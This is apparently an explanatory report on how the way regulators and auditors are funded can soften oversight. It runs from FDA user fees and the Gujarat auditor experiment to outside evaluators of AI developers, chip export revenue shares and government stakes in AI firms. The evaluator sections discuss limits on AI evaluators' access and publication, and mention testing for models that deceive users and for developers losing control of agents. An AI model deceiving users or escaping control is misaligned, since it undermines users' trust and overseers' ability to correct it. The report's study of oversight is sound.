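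### Drug reviews against the clock

Before 1992, Congress paid for the FDA's reviews of new medicines, and a review commonly took more than two years. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug makers and hire more reviewers. In exchange, the agency agreed to decide on most standard applications within twelve months and on most priority ones within six. According to the GAO, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's work on human medicines.

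Like other user fees, the FDA's is due whatever the agency decides, and a drug maker that wants to sell in the United States has no other regulator to turn to, so it can't use the fee to reward a favourable decision. But the law authorising the fee expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry. The FDA would lose much of its staff if the law lapsed, which weakens its position when asking for more time.

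*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether drugs approved just before those deadlines had more safety problems. It found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

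FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the team's records were wrong, and that correcting them left the link no longer statistically significant. Carpenter's team revised its data and defended the conclusion. In 2012 he and three other colleagues published an analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

Even if the pattern is real, it is a problem with the deadlines more than the fees. If Congress had imposed the same deadlines but paid for the reviews out of taxes, reviewers would have rushed just as much. The fees did, however, give the industry a say in the agency's priorities. Until 2002, for example, the FDA could not spend fee money on monitoring drugs already on the market.

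It is also far from clear that the public lost. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to medicines saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew took at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the total loss would have to be at least two and a half times that figure to outweigh the gain.

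### A regulator that could lose its lenders

The 1989 law that banned the thrifts' supervisory goodwill also created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to supervise them. The OTS got its funding from assessments on the lenders it oversaw. Unlike a drug maker, a lender could change regulators by changing its charter, and it would then pay its assessments to the new regulator.

Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. Its executives told the Washington Post in 2008 that the OTS had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator than the one they had. This is good evidence that the agency competed for customers by offering leniency. But Countrywide had already made most of its worst loans before the switch, so the case is poor evidence that leniency caused its losses.

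The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated Washington Mutual and got between 12 and 15 percent of its revenue from the bank. A Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, yet the agency did not force it to improve its lending. The agency's director called the bank his "largest constituent". The bank failed in September 2008 with $307 billion in assets, the largest US bank failure up to that time, and Congress abolished the OTS two years later.

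Thrifts had to concentrate on housing loans, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor. The regulator that Countrywide left was also funded by fees from the banks it supervised. State-chartered banks allow a cleaner comparison because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy, so an agency can be lenient for reasons unrelated to its own income.

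### Oil revenue and aircraft certificates

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased out offshore oil tracts, collected the royalties and regulated drilling safety. Almost all of the royalties, which came to billions of dollars a year, went to the Treasury and the states rather than the agency's own budget, so companies could not deprive it of funding by drilling less. But its political superiors judged it by the revenue it brought in, and a safety rule that delayed a well also delayed the royalties.

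In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service both regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from it. The presidential commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), concluded that the agency had pursued revenue at the expense of safety. It also blamed Congress for underfunding the agency and said inspectors lacked the training to judge deepwater wells. Those problems would have remained even if another office had collected the money. After the spill, the Interior Department split revenue, leasing and safety among three offices.

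The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees certify much of the work on its behalf. Boeing therefore paid the people who decided whether most of its 737 MAX met federal rules. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

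A House committee investigation found in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. In an internal 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. But delegation was not the only failure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own staff about the system, a deception that could have happened without delegation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

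### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody can rerun these cases with a different source of money, which limits all of them as evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that came close to doing this. The state required many polluting factories to commission regular environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system, left the other 240 under the old one, and followed both groups for two years.

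Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Engineers then revisited a random sample of the factories and measured the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The old system produced largely fictional results. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors placed almost three-quarters of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only about a fifth belonged.

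Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. Many of the same firms audited factories under both the old and new systems at the same time but were honest only under the new one, so the change came from their incentives rather than from better auditors. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This modest drop came from changing who hired the auditor and who checked the work, with no change to the pollution limits.

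The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, but an invented example shows how each could matter. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep it for ten years. If an honest report has a 50 percent chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $20 million, it costs only $1 million on average. Random assignment and a central pool remove the cost of an honest report, because the client can no longer fire the auditor. If rechecks raise the chance of exposure to 30 percent, a false report costs $6 million on average, and the auditor does better to tell the truth even if the client still does the hiring.

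In a related experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists doubled government inspections and found little effect on average pollution. Extra inspections do not help much if the regulator was already finding the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Who pays to examine frontier AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays one of its evaluators directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff of the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said the money should come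 from a pooled or government fund, but that none existed yet.

The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole might meet this standard. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue, far below Washington Mutual's share of the OTS budget. But the work falls to Faculty, a much smaller specialist unit that could depend far more on the contract. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, and an alarming report about Claude could make that service harder to sell.

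METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its tests. It relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier developers. Some donors presumably support METR because they fear an AI catastrophe, so their donations might also give it a reason to find danger. But no developer can cut METR's budget as Washington Mutual could have cut the OTS's.

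### Access can work like a fee

A developer can still decide whether METR sees its unreleased models at all. In early 2026, METR examined internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that any company could drop out silently before approving the release of its information. The report acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with the companies influenced how it designed the exercise and made some smaller judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment.

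METR stands by its conclusions and, to its credit, disclosed all this, which the Gujarat auditors did not. But an evaluator that needs to be invited back has some of the same incentives as one that needs to be hired again. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight.

The arrangements of October and November 2026 give evaluators more access. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed a White House accord that included a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators, and Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded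 assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table gives the terms for three of these placements. The terms at OpenAI come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
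|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
| What the developer can keep out of print | Sensitive information in set categories; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

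Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it may not publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit because a dangerous ability will often appear first in a model the company has not released, and the public will learn nothing about it from this pilot.

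Apollo's staff cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

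Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a model deceives its users, because the users would want to know at once.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, looks more like a contractor than an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though declining suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

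### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR published its first results from this closer access in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these results, a broader right than the set categories in the table allow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

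METR was nevertheless willing to disagree with its host in public, which a Gujarat auditor worried about next year's contract would have been unlikely to do. Anthropic's August risk report had covered the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

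However, neither readers nor legislators can check METR's reasoning. A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, replied that the company could not share the unredacted report even with the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In Gujarat, engineers could recheck a reading by putting a second instrument in the same chimney. Rechecking METR's work would require a second team with the same access, which Anthropic would have to grant. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

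### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the American and British governments' own testing bodies. The US body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic plans to spend an average of twenty times that each year on evaluation. The British body, now the AI Security Institute, began in 2023 with £100 million and is part of the government's science and technology department. It also helps fund METR, so some public money already reaches evaluators outside government.

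Neither body gets its budget from developers, but both have relied on them for access to models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements letting the American institute test their models before release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both governments' institutes among its outside testers and said it had given such testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. A company that can stop sending early versions has some hold over a government tester, much as it does over METR, and a tester with a small budget will find it harder to manage without the company's help.

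The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator a stronger position. Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

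## What happens to oversight when the government takes a share of an AI company or its sales?

A government that takes a cut of a company's sales or owns its shares earns more when the company does. That can give it a reason to go easy on the company, much like an inspector who needs a developer's fees or goodwill. The Trump administration has tried both arrangements with chipmakers, and in 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the government shares.

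### Fifteen percent of a banned chip

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and AMD from selling a comparable chip, the MI308. The Tax Policy Center explains that these were not the companies' best products but were advanced enough to worry security experts. In August Trump announced that both companies could have export licences if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that Nvidia would have owed the government $1.1 billion on the roughly $7.1 billion of H20s it had expected to sell in a single quarter.

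Trump called the H20 "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025), which implied that selling it would do little harm. He also said that if he allowed the sales, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something" (quoted in Dong, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could see it spreading to other industries (Reason, *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales*, 2025).

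The president stated the link himself, so this is one of the clearest light-touch bargains in the AI industry. But Nvidia never paid. In a filing later that August, quoted by Capital Brief, it told investors that it had received licences but shipped no H20s under them, and that the government had published no regulation requiring the 15 percent. In December 2026 its general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified under oath that the company had shipped "not very much" in the end and had paid nothing on it. He explained that no statute or regulation required a payment, according to Gooding (2026), *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*.

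AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay the government 15 percent of its MI308 chip sales to China (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). AMD sold about $390 million of those chips to China in the last quarter of that year. The government's share would be about $58 million, but it is unclear whether the government received it.

In the H20 deal, the government granted its concession before it received the money. Nvidia then had a good legal reason not to pay, and a bargain that breaks the law is hard to enforce even when both sides have announced it.

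### Twenty-five percent of a better one

In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to the H200, a much more powerful chip, at the 25 percent rate he had negotiated with Huang. This time he created a way to collect the money. Under a January 2026 proclamation, H200s bound for China must travel from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States, where they incur a 25 percent import duty and an outside laboratory tests them. Nearly all chips that stay in the United States are exempt, so the duty falls almost entirely on those going to China.

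The government has probably collected little so far from its share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. Deliveries under the new licences were still negligible in July 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first limited batches arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) attributes the low sales to controls by both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia left data-centre chip sales to China out of its revenue forecast.

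The government could collect much more. Huang told Congress that the Chinese market his company had left was worth about $100 billion a year, Cameron reports. A 25% share of that would bring the Treasury $25 billion a year.

### What the law says about selling licences

Under the Export Control Reform Act, which governs the licences, "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application. Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that a share of revenue is such a fee. This seems right for the H20, and Teter read the Act the same way.

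The H200 charge is more open to dispute. Customs officers collect it as a duty, so the government can say that the Commerce Department charges nothing for the licence. Dong replies that a company cannot use the licence without paying the duty, so the government has only changed where it collects the fee. She also doubts that the president had the power to impose the duty. He relied on a statute that lets him adjust imports to protect national security, but these chips enter the country only because he requires them to pass through it on their way elsewhere. If the real purpose is to raise revenue, the charge is a tax, which only Congress can create.

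The Constitution's ban on any tax or duty on goods exported from a state is a separate obstacle. The ban may not cover H20s, which go to China from Taiwan, but H200s go through the United States first. That detour allowed the government to call its charge an import duty, but it also made the charge look more like an export tax.

The courts will rule on the arrangement only if someone sues. Dong lists many companies that could show an injury, including cloud providers that might lose Chinese customers and American developers that would compete with better-equipped Chinese ones. The Cato Institute thought the original 15 percent deal was probably unconstitutional but might not be challenged soon. Nvidia values access to the Chinese market more than the 25 percent it would give up. Many of the other possible plaintiffs buy Nvidia's chips or need the administration's goodwill, so they have reasons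 not to sue even if they would win.

### Did the money change the security decision?

Critics of the sales objected that the government was trading away security. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that a lack of advanced chips was the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI, and he credited Trump's own first-term export controls with helping to create that shortage (Pottinger, 2026). Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that risking national security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". The objection came from both parties. When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door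 must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026).

The administration had its own security argument for the sales. According to a press report quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), officials had concluded that a system built by the Chinese company Huawei performed as well as one of Nvidia's best. If China could soon supply itself, refusing to sell it an older American chip would achieve little. Pottinger thought this exaggerated China's progress. But officials who believed it might have allowed the sales without a fee, in which case the 25 percent was added to a decision they had already made. Teter's testimony fits that account fairly well. He described Trump "casting around" and asking what a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would do to Nvidia's business, as someone might who had already decided to allow the sales and was setting the price. Trump's remark about the H20 suggests instead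 that the fee mattered to the decision, since he presented the payment as his condition.

The prospect of revenue has so far not stopped the government from tightening other rules. BigGo Finance reports that since mid-November 2026 Washington has extended its controls to data centres in third countries that rent computing power to Chinese users. This is some evidence against the fear that revenue makes a regulator lenient, but it is weak because the government had hardly any revenue to lose.

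The clearest sign of weak oversight was that Nvidia helped write the terms of its own sales to China, though this had no direct connection with the government's share of those sales. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports from the transcript that a senior Commerce Department official asked Teter, the lawyer, to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy the chips. Teter sent a draft to the prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for the government. An agency with more staff and expertise might have written the terms itself. Teter also knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the delivered H200s had gone.

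### A tenth of Intel

The government also became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Trump announced that it would take 9.9 percent of the company two weeks after he called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his business ties to China. The government paid for the shares with about $8.9 billion in federal grants it had already promised to Intel. It also dropped conditions on $2.2 billion of earlier grants that had given it the right to reclaim the money or share in the profits from it.

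The government's stake in Intel is passive on paper, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses a New York Times report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Lutnick's department also issues export licences, so a company that needed one might have found the suggestion hard to ignore.

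Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026. Other chip stocks had risen too, but Mallaby notes that Intel had far outpaced the main chip-stock index. He adds that the company had cut about 15 percent of its workforce since the deal, although the original grants were meant partly to create jobs.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the stake argue that the president and federal agencies need permission from Congress to become part-owners of a listed company. According to Patterson, a House bill would create a legal framework for such investments and retroactively approve existing ones. By that summer the government had 30 of these investments, worth $26.7 billion, across several departments. In the 2008 financial crisis it took far larger stakes, including about 60 percent of General Motors, but it had approval from Congress and sold its shares within about five years.

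### OpenAI's offer

The government bought its stake in Intel with existing grant money, whereas OpenAI proposed to give shares away. OpenAI first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 it published a paper proposing a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. On 5 June Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies. On 2 July the Financial Times reported the 5 percent offer, which OpenAI wanted other developers to match.

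Accounts differ on how far the talks had gone. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of discussions about donating a stake of between 1 and 5 percent. Both may be accurate, since talks can last a year without settling any terms. Anthropic was reportedly not in the talks, although it had published a paper supporting investment accounts for citizens.

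The offer was still a proposal in early December 2026. By then Trump was publicly considering a stake in Nvidia instead. White House officials took that idea seriously, Cameron reports, but Trump had not yet raised it with the company. If he went ahead, the government would license Nvidia's exports, take a quarter of the proceeds and own part of the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger public stake, through a one-time 50 percent tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. The shares would give the government votes and board seats. They would also give it a far bigger financial interest in the companies' success, even though the companies would not be getting lighter rules in exchange.

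OpenAI says it made the offer because it wants the public to share in the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Mallaby thinks Altman wanted to show the stock market that the government was on OpenAI's side and would steer contracts to it, as Lutnick had tried to do for Intel. On that view, OpenAI hoped for customers rather than lighter safety rules.

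### The summer of release controls

When the Financial Times published its report, the government was also deciding when AI companies could release their models. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5, because of a government order to keep the technology from foreign nationals. Days later OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's wide release at the administration's request. The government lifted the curbs on Anthropic on 30 June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). For a few weeks, the United States had an improvised form of release approval, the strictest kind of AI safety rule, without a law setting out how it should work.

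Altman complained that the process was not quite "optimal". On 1 July, the day before the report about the stake, he proposed an international forum led by the United States to set standards for AI. Axios suggested that such a forum might let the government invest in the companies without regulating them so heavily, which would make the proposed stake and the forum parts of one bargain. This is speculation, but the concern is reasonable.

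The dates don't establish a link between the proposed stake and the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been discussing a stake for more than a year before the government held back the model, so it did not come up with the offer to get the model released. Anthropic got its own restrictions lifted though it was reportedly not in the talks about a stake, so a developer evidently did not need to offer shares to win a concession. OpenAI might still have pressed the idea harder once it needed a favour. Evidence for that would have to come from the discussions themselves, such as a message mentioning both the shares and the release date.

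### Would a shareholder be a lenient regulator?

Even without a corrupt agreement, a stake could affect later decisions. Axios pointed out that it would give the government "a vested interest" in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- Officials can change an AI company's value by deciding when it may release a model.
- If the government owns shares, it gains when that value rises.
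- This gain makes officials more willing to approve a release.
- Some of the extra releases will cause harm that outweighs their benefits.

The events of June 2026 support the claim that officials can affect a company's value. Whether they would care about the effect on the government's shares is less clear. Any gain would go to a public fund or to citizens' accounts, so an official who approved a release would not benefit personally the way she might from a job offer or a company leader's donation to her campaign. But politicians like to take credit for a rising fund, and if the shares were in millions of voters' accounts, delaying a model could become as unpopular as raising a tax. Spreading the benefits more widely could therefore put officials under more pressure.

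The Intel stake shows that officials will promote a company the government partly owns, but there is no comparable evidence yet that a stake has changed a safety decision. Mallaby argues more generally that the government might want to help a company it owned even when doing so went against national security.

A financial stake that makes officials more lenient might improve their decisions if they had been holding back harmless models out of excessive caution. Whether a stake makes oversight worse therefore depends on how good those decisions would be without it.

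### How much difference would 5 percent make?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that a small stake without votes would change very little. The example from earlier in this report helps to test this. Dropping a safety rule saves five developers $10 billion and costs society $20 billion overall. Suppose the government owns a share *s* of each developer, receives no other payment, and values a dollar in its fund as highly as a dollar of campaign money. It will drop the rule if

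s × $10 billion ≥ a × $20 billion

where *a* is again the weight it puts on a dollar of public welfare. The table gives the highest weight at which the government would drop the rule. The last column assumes that officials believe the chance of disaster is 0.35 percent instead of 1 percent, which reduces the expected loss to society from $20 billion to $0.5 billion.

| Government's stake | Its gain from dropping the rule | Highest weight if officials believe the chance is 1% | Highest weight if they believe it is 0.35% |
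|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | 0.025 | 1 |
| 10% | $1 billion | 0.05 | 2 |
| 50% | $5 billion | 0.25 | 10 |

When the rule is clearly worth keeping, a 5 percent stake would sway only a government that hardly cared about the public. Even the estimate for Nepal, 0.06, was more than twice the weight in the table. But when the decision is close, the same stake could sway a government that valued the public's dollar as much as its own. Decisions about frontier models may often look close, because nobody knows the probability of disaster. A stake could also make officials more willing to believe the lower probability, which would do more damage than the $0.5 billion itself.

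The lack of votes is a weaker defence, because a government with non-voting shares still gains when the share price rises. It keeps the conflict of interest but gives up potentially useful influence over the company.

If the government held a stake only in OpenAI, it would have a reason to favour that company over Anthropic or Google, perhaps by approving its models sooner. Equal stakes in every leading developer would remove that reason but give the government an interest in lighter rules for all of them.

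### Can ownership make a company safer?

Sanders's plan suggests the opposite answer, that the government should own enough of a company to control it. Government-appointed directors could see test results that a developer might otherwise hide from its regulator. A government with half the votes might also be able to delay a dangerous model without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

Publicly owned facilities offer a test of whether government control improves compliance. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities subject to the same US laws: power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break the air rules, and those that did were 20 percent less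 likely to be fined. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones, and regulators were slightly less likely to take formal action against them.

Konisky and Teodoro explain this partly by the cost of complying. A town that wants to repair its waterworks has to raise water bills or taxes, which angers voters, while a private company can more easily pass on the cost or raise money from investors. Public managers also have political allies who can ask a regulator for leniency. Fines also deter them less, because the money comes from the public rather than from an owner's profits.

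These results count against the idea that public ownership by itself makes an organisation safer, but they apply only partly to AI. The utilities were wholly public, so the study is weak evidence about a 5 percent stake. They also had no shareholders hoping for a higher share price, which is the main worry about OpenAI. Their owner was usually a local government, while the regulator was a state or federal one. If the federal government held a stake in an AI company, it would be both owner and regulator, and its regulators would answer to the same president as the managers of its shares. That would make it easier for the government to protect the company than it was for a town to protect its waterworks.

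### Sharing the gains without owning the companies

The best argument for a government stake is that it would share the gains from AI more widely. If AI raises profits and reduces the demand for human work, most of the gains will otherwise go to people who already own shares. Mallaby notes that the bottom half of Americans own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth. Giving them part of the gains through a public fund could be worth some extra risk of lenient regulation.

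A government can also share the gains through taxes. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, so it has a financial interest in profitable AI companies whether or not it owns shares. But it has the same interest in every other industry, including those that an AI accident would damage, and that interest doesn't depend on one developer's share price.

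A profits tax brings in nothing from a company that is losing money, as Mallaby says OpenAI is. Shares would immediately give the public a claim on the company's future profits. A tax on AI companies' revenue would bring in money immediately, but it would make the government's income depend on their sales, as the tobacco payments and the chip duty do.

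## Have donations and lobbying bought weaker AI rules in Washington?

AI companies and their executives have greatly increased their political spending since 2024. This money goes to lobbyists, election campaigns and projects that a president cares about, whereas the duty on chips goes to the Treasury and shares in a developer would go to a public fund. Over the same period, the federal government has dropped one AI safety rule and delayed another, but it is much harder to show that the spending caused either decision.

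### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog group. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

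Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most among them, according to Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that in the first quarter Meta spent $7.1 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million. Issue One (2026), which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, calculated that Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

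These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, which for Meta includes privacy and children's use of social media, so they don't measure spending on weaker safety rules. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic has outspent OpenAI this year, and its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic generally supports stricter rules in all three areas.

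### Gifts to the president's causes

Trump's second inauguration raised a record $245 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Sam Altman gave $1 million of it, his largest direct political contribution. A week before the ceremony, Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. The Brennan Center found no other contribution by the company in federal campaign records.

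Technology companies are also helping to pay for a new White House ballroom, which Trump says will cost $400 million, all from private donors. OpenSecrets reports that the donors include Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Trump announced the project on 31 July 2025, eight days after publishing his AI Action Plan, which promised faster permits for data centres and fewer regulatory barriers. Alphabet, Microsoft and Palantir had all submitted recommendations for the plan. GoLocalProv's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape* highlights this overlap, but the White House had asked the whole industry and universities for advice, so many organisations that gave nothing to the ballroom also contributed to the plan. A company could have donated in gratitude for the plan, in hope of later favours, or because refusing seemed risky.

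The gifts to MAGA Inc. are harder to explain as ordinary campaign support, because donors usually give to a super PAC to help its candidate win, and the Constitution bars Trump from running again. The only other president whose super PACs raised large sums after his election was Joe Biden, who was expected to seek a second term. MAGA Inc. can still spend on other Republicans, so a donor may simply want the party to hold Congress, but a donor with only that aim could have given to the party's congressional super PACs without doing the president a favour.

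### Super PACs on both sides

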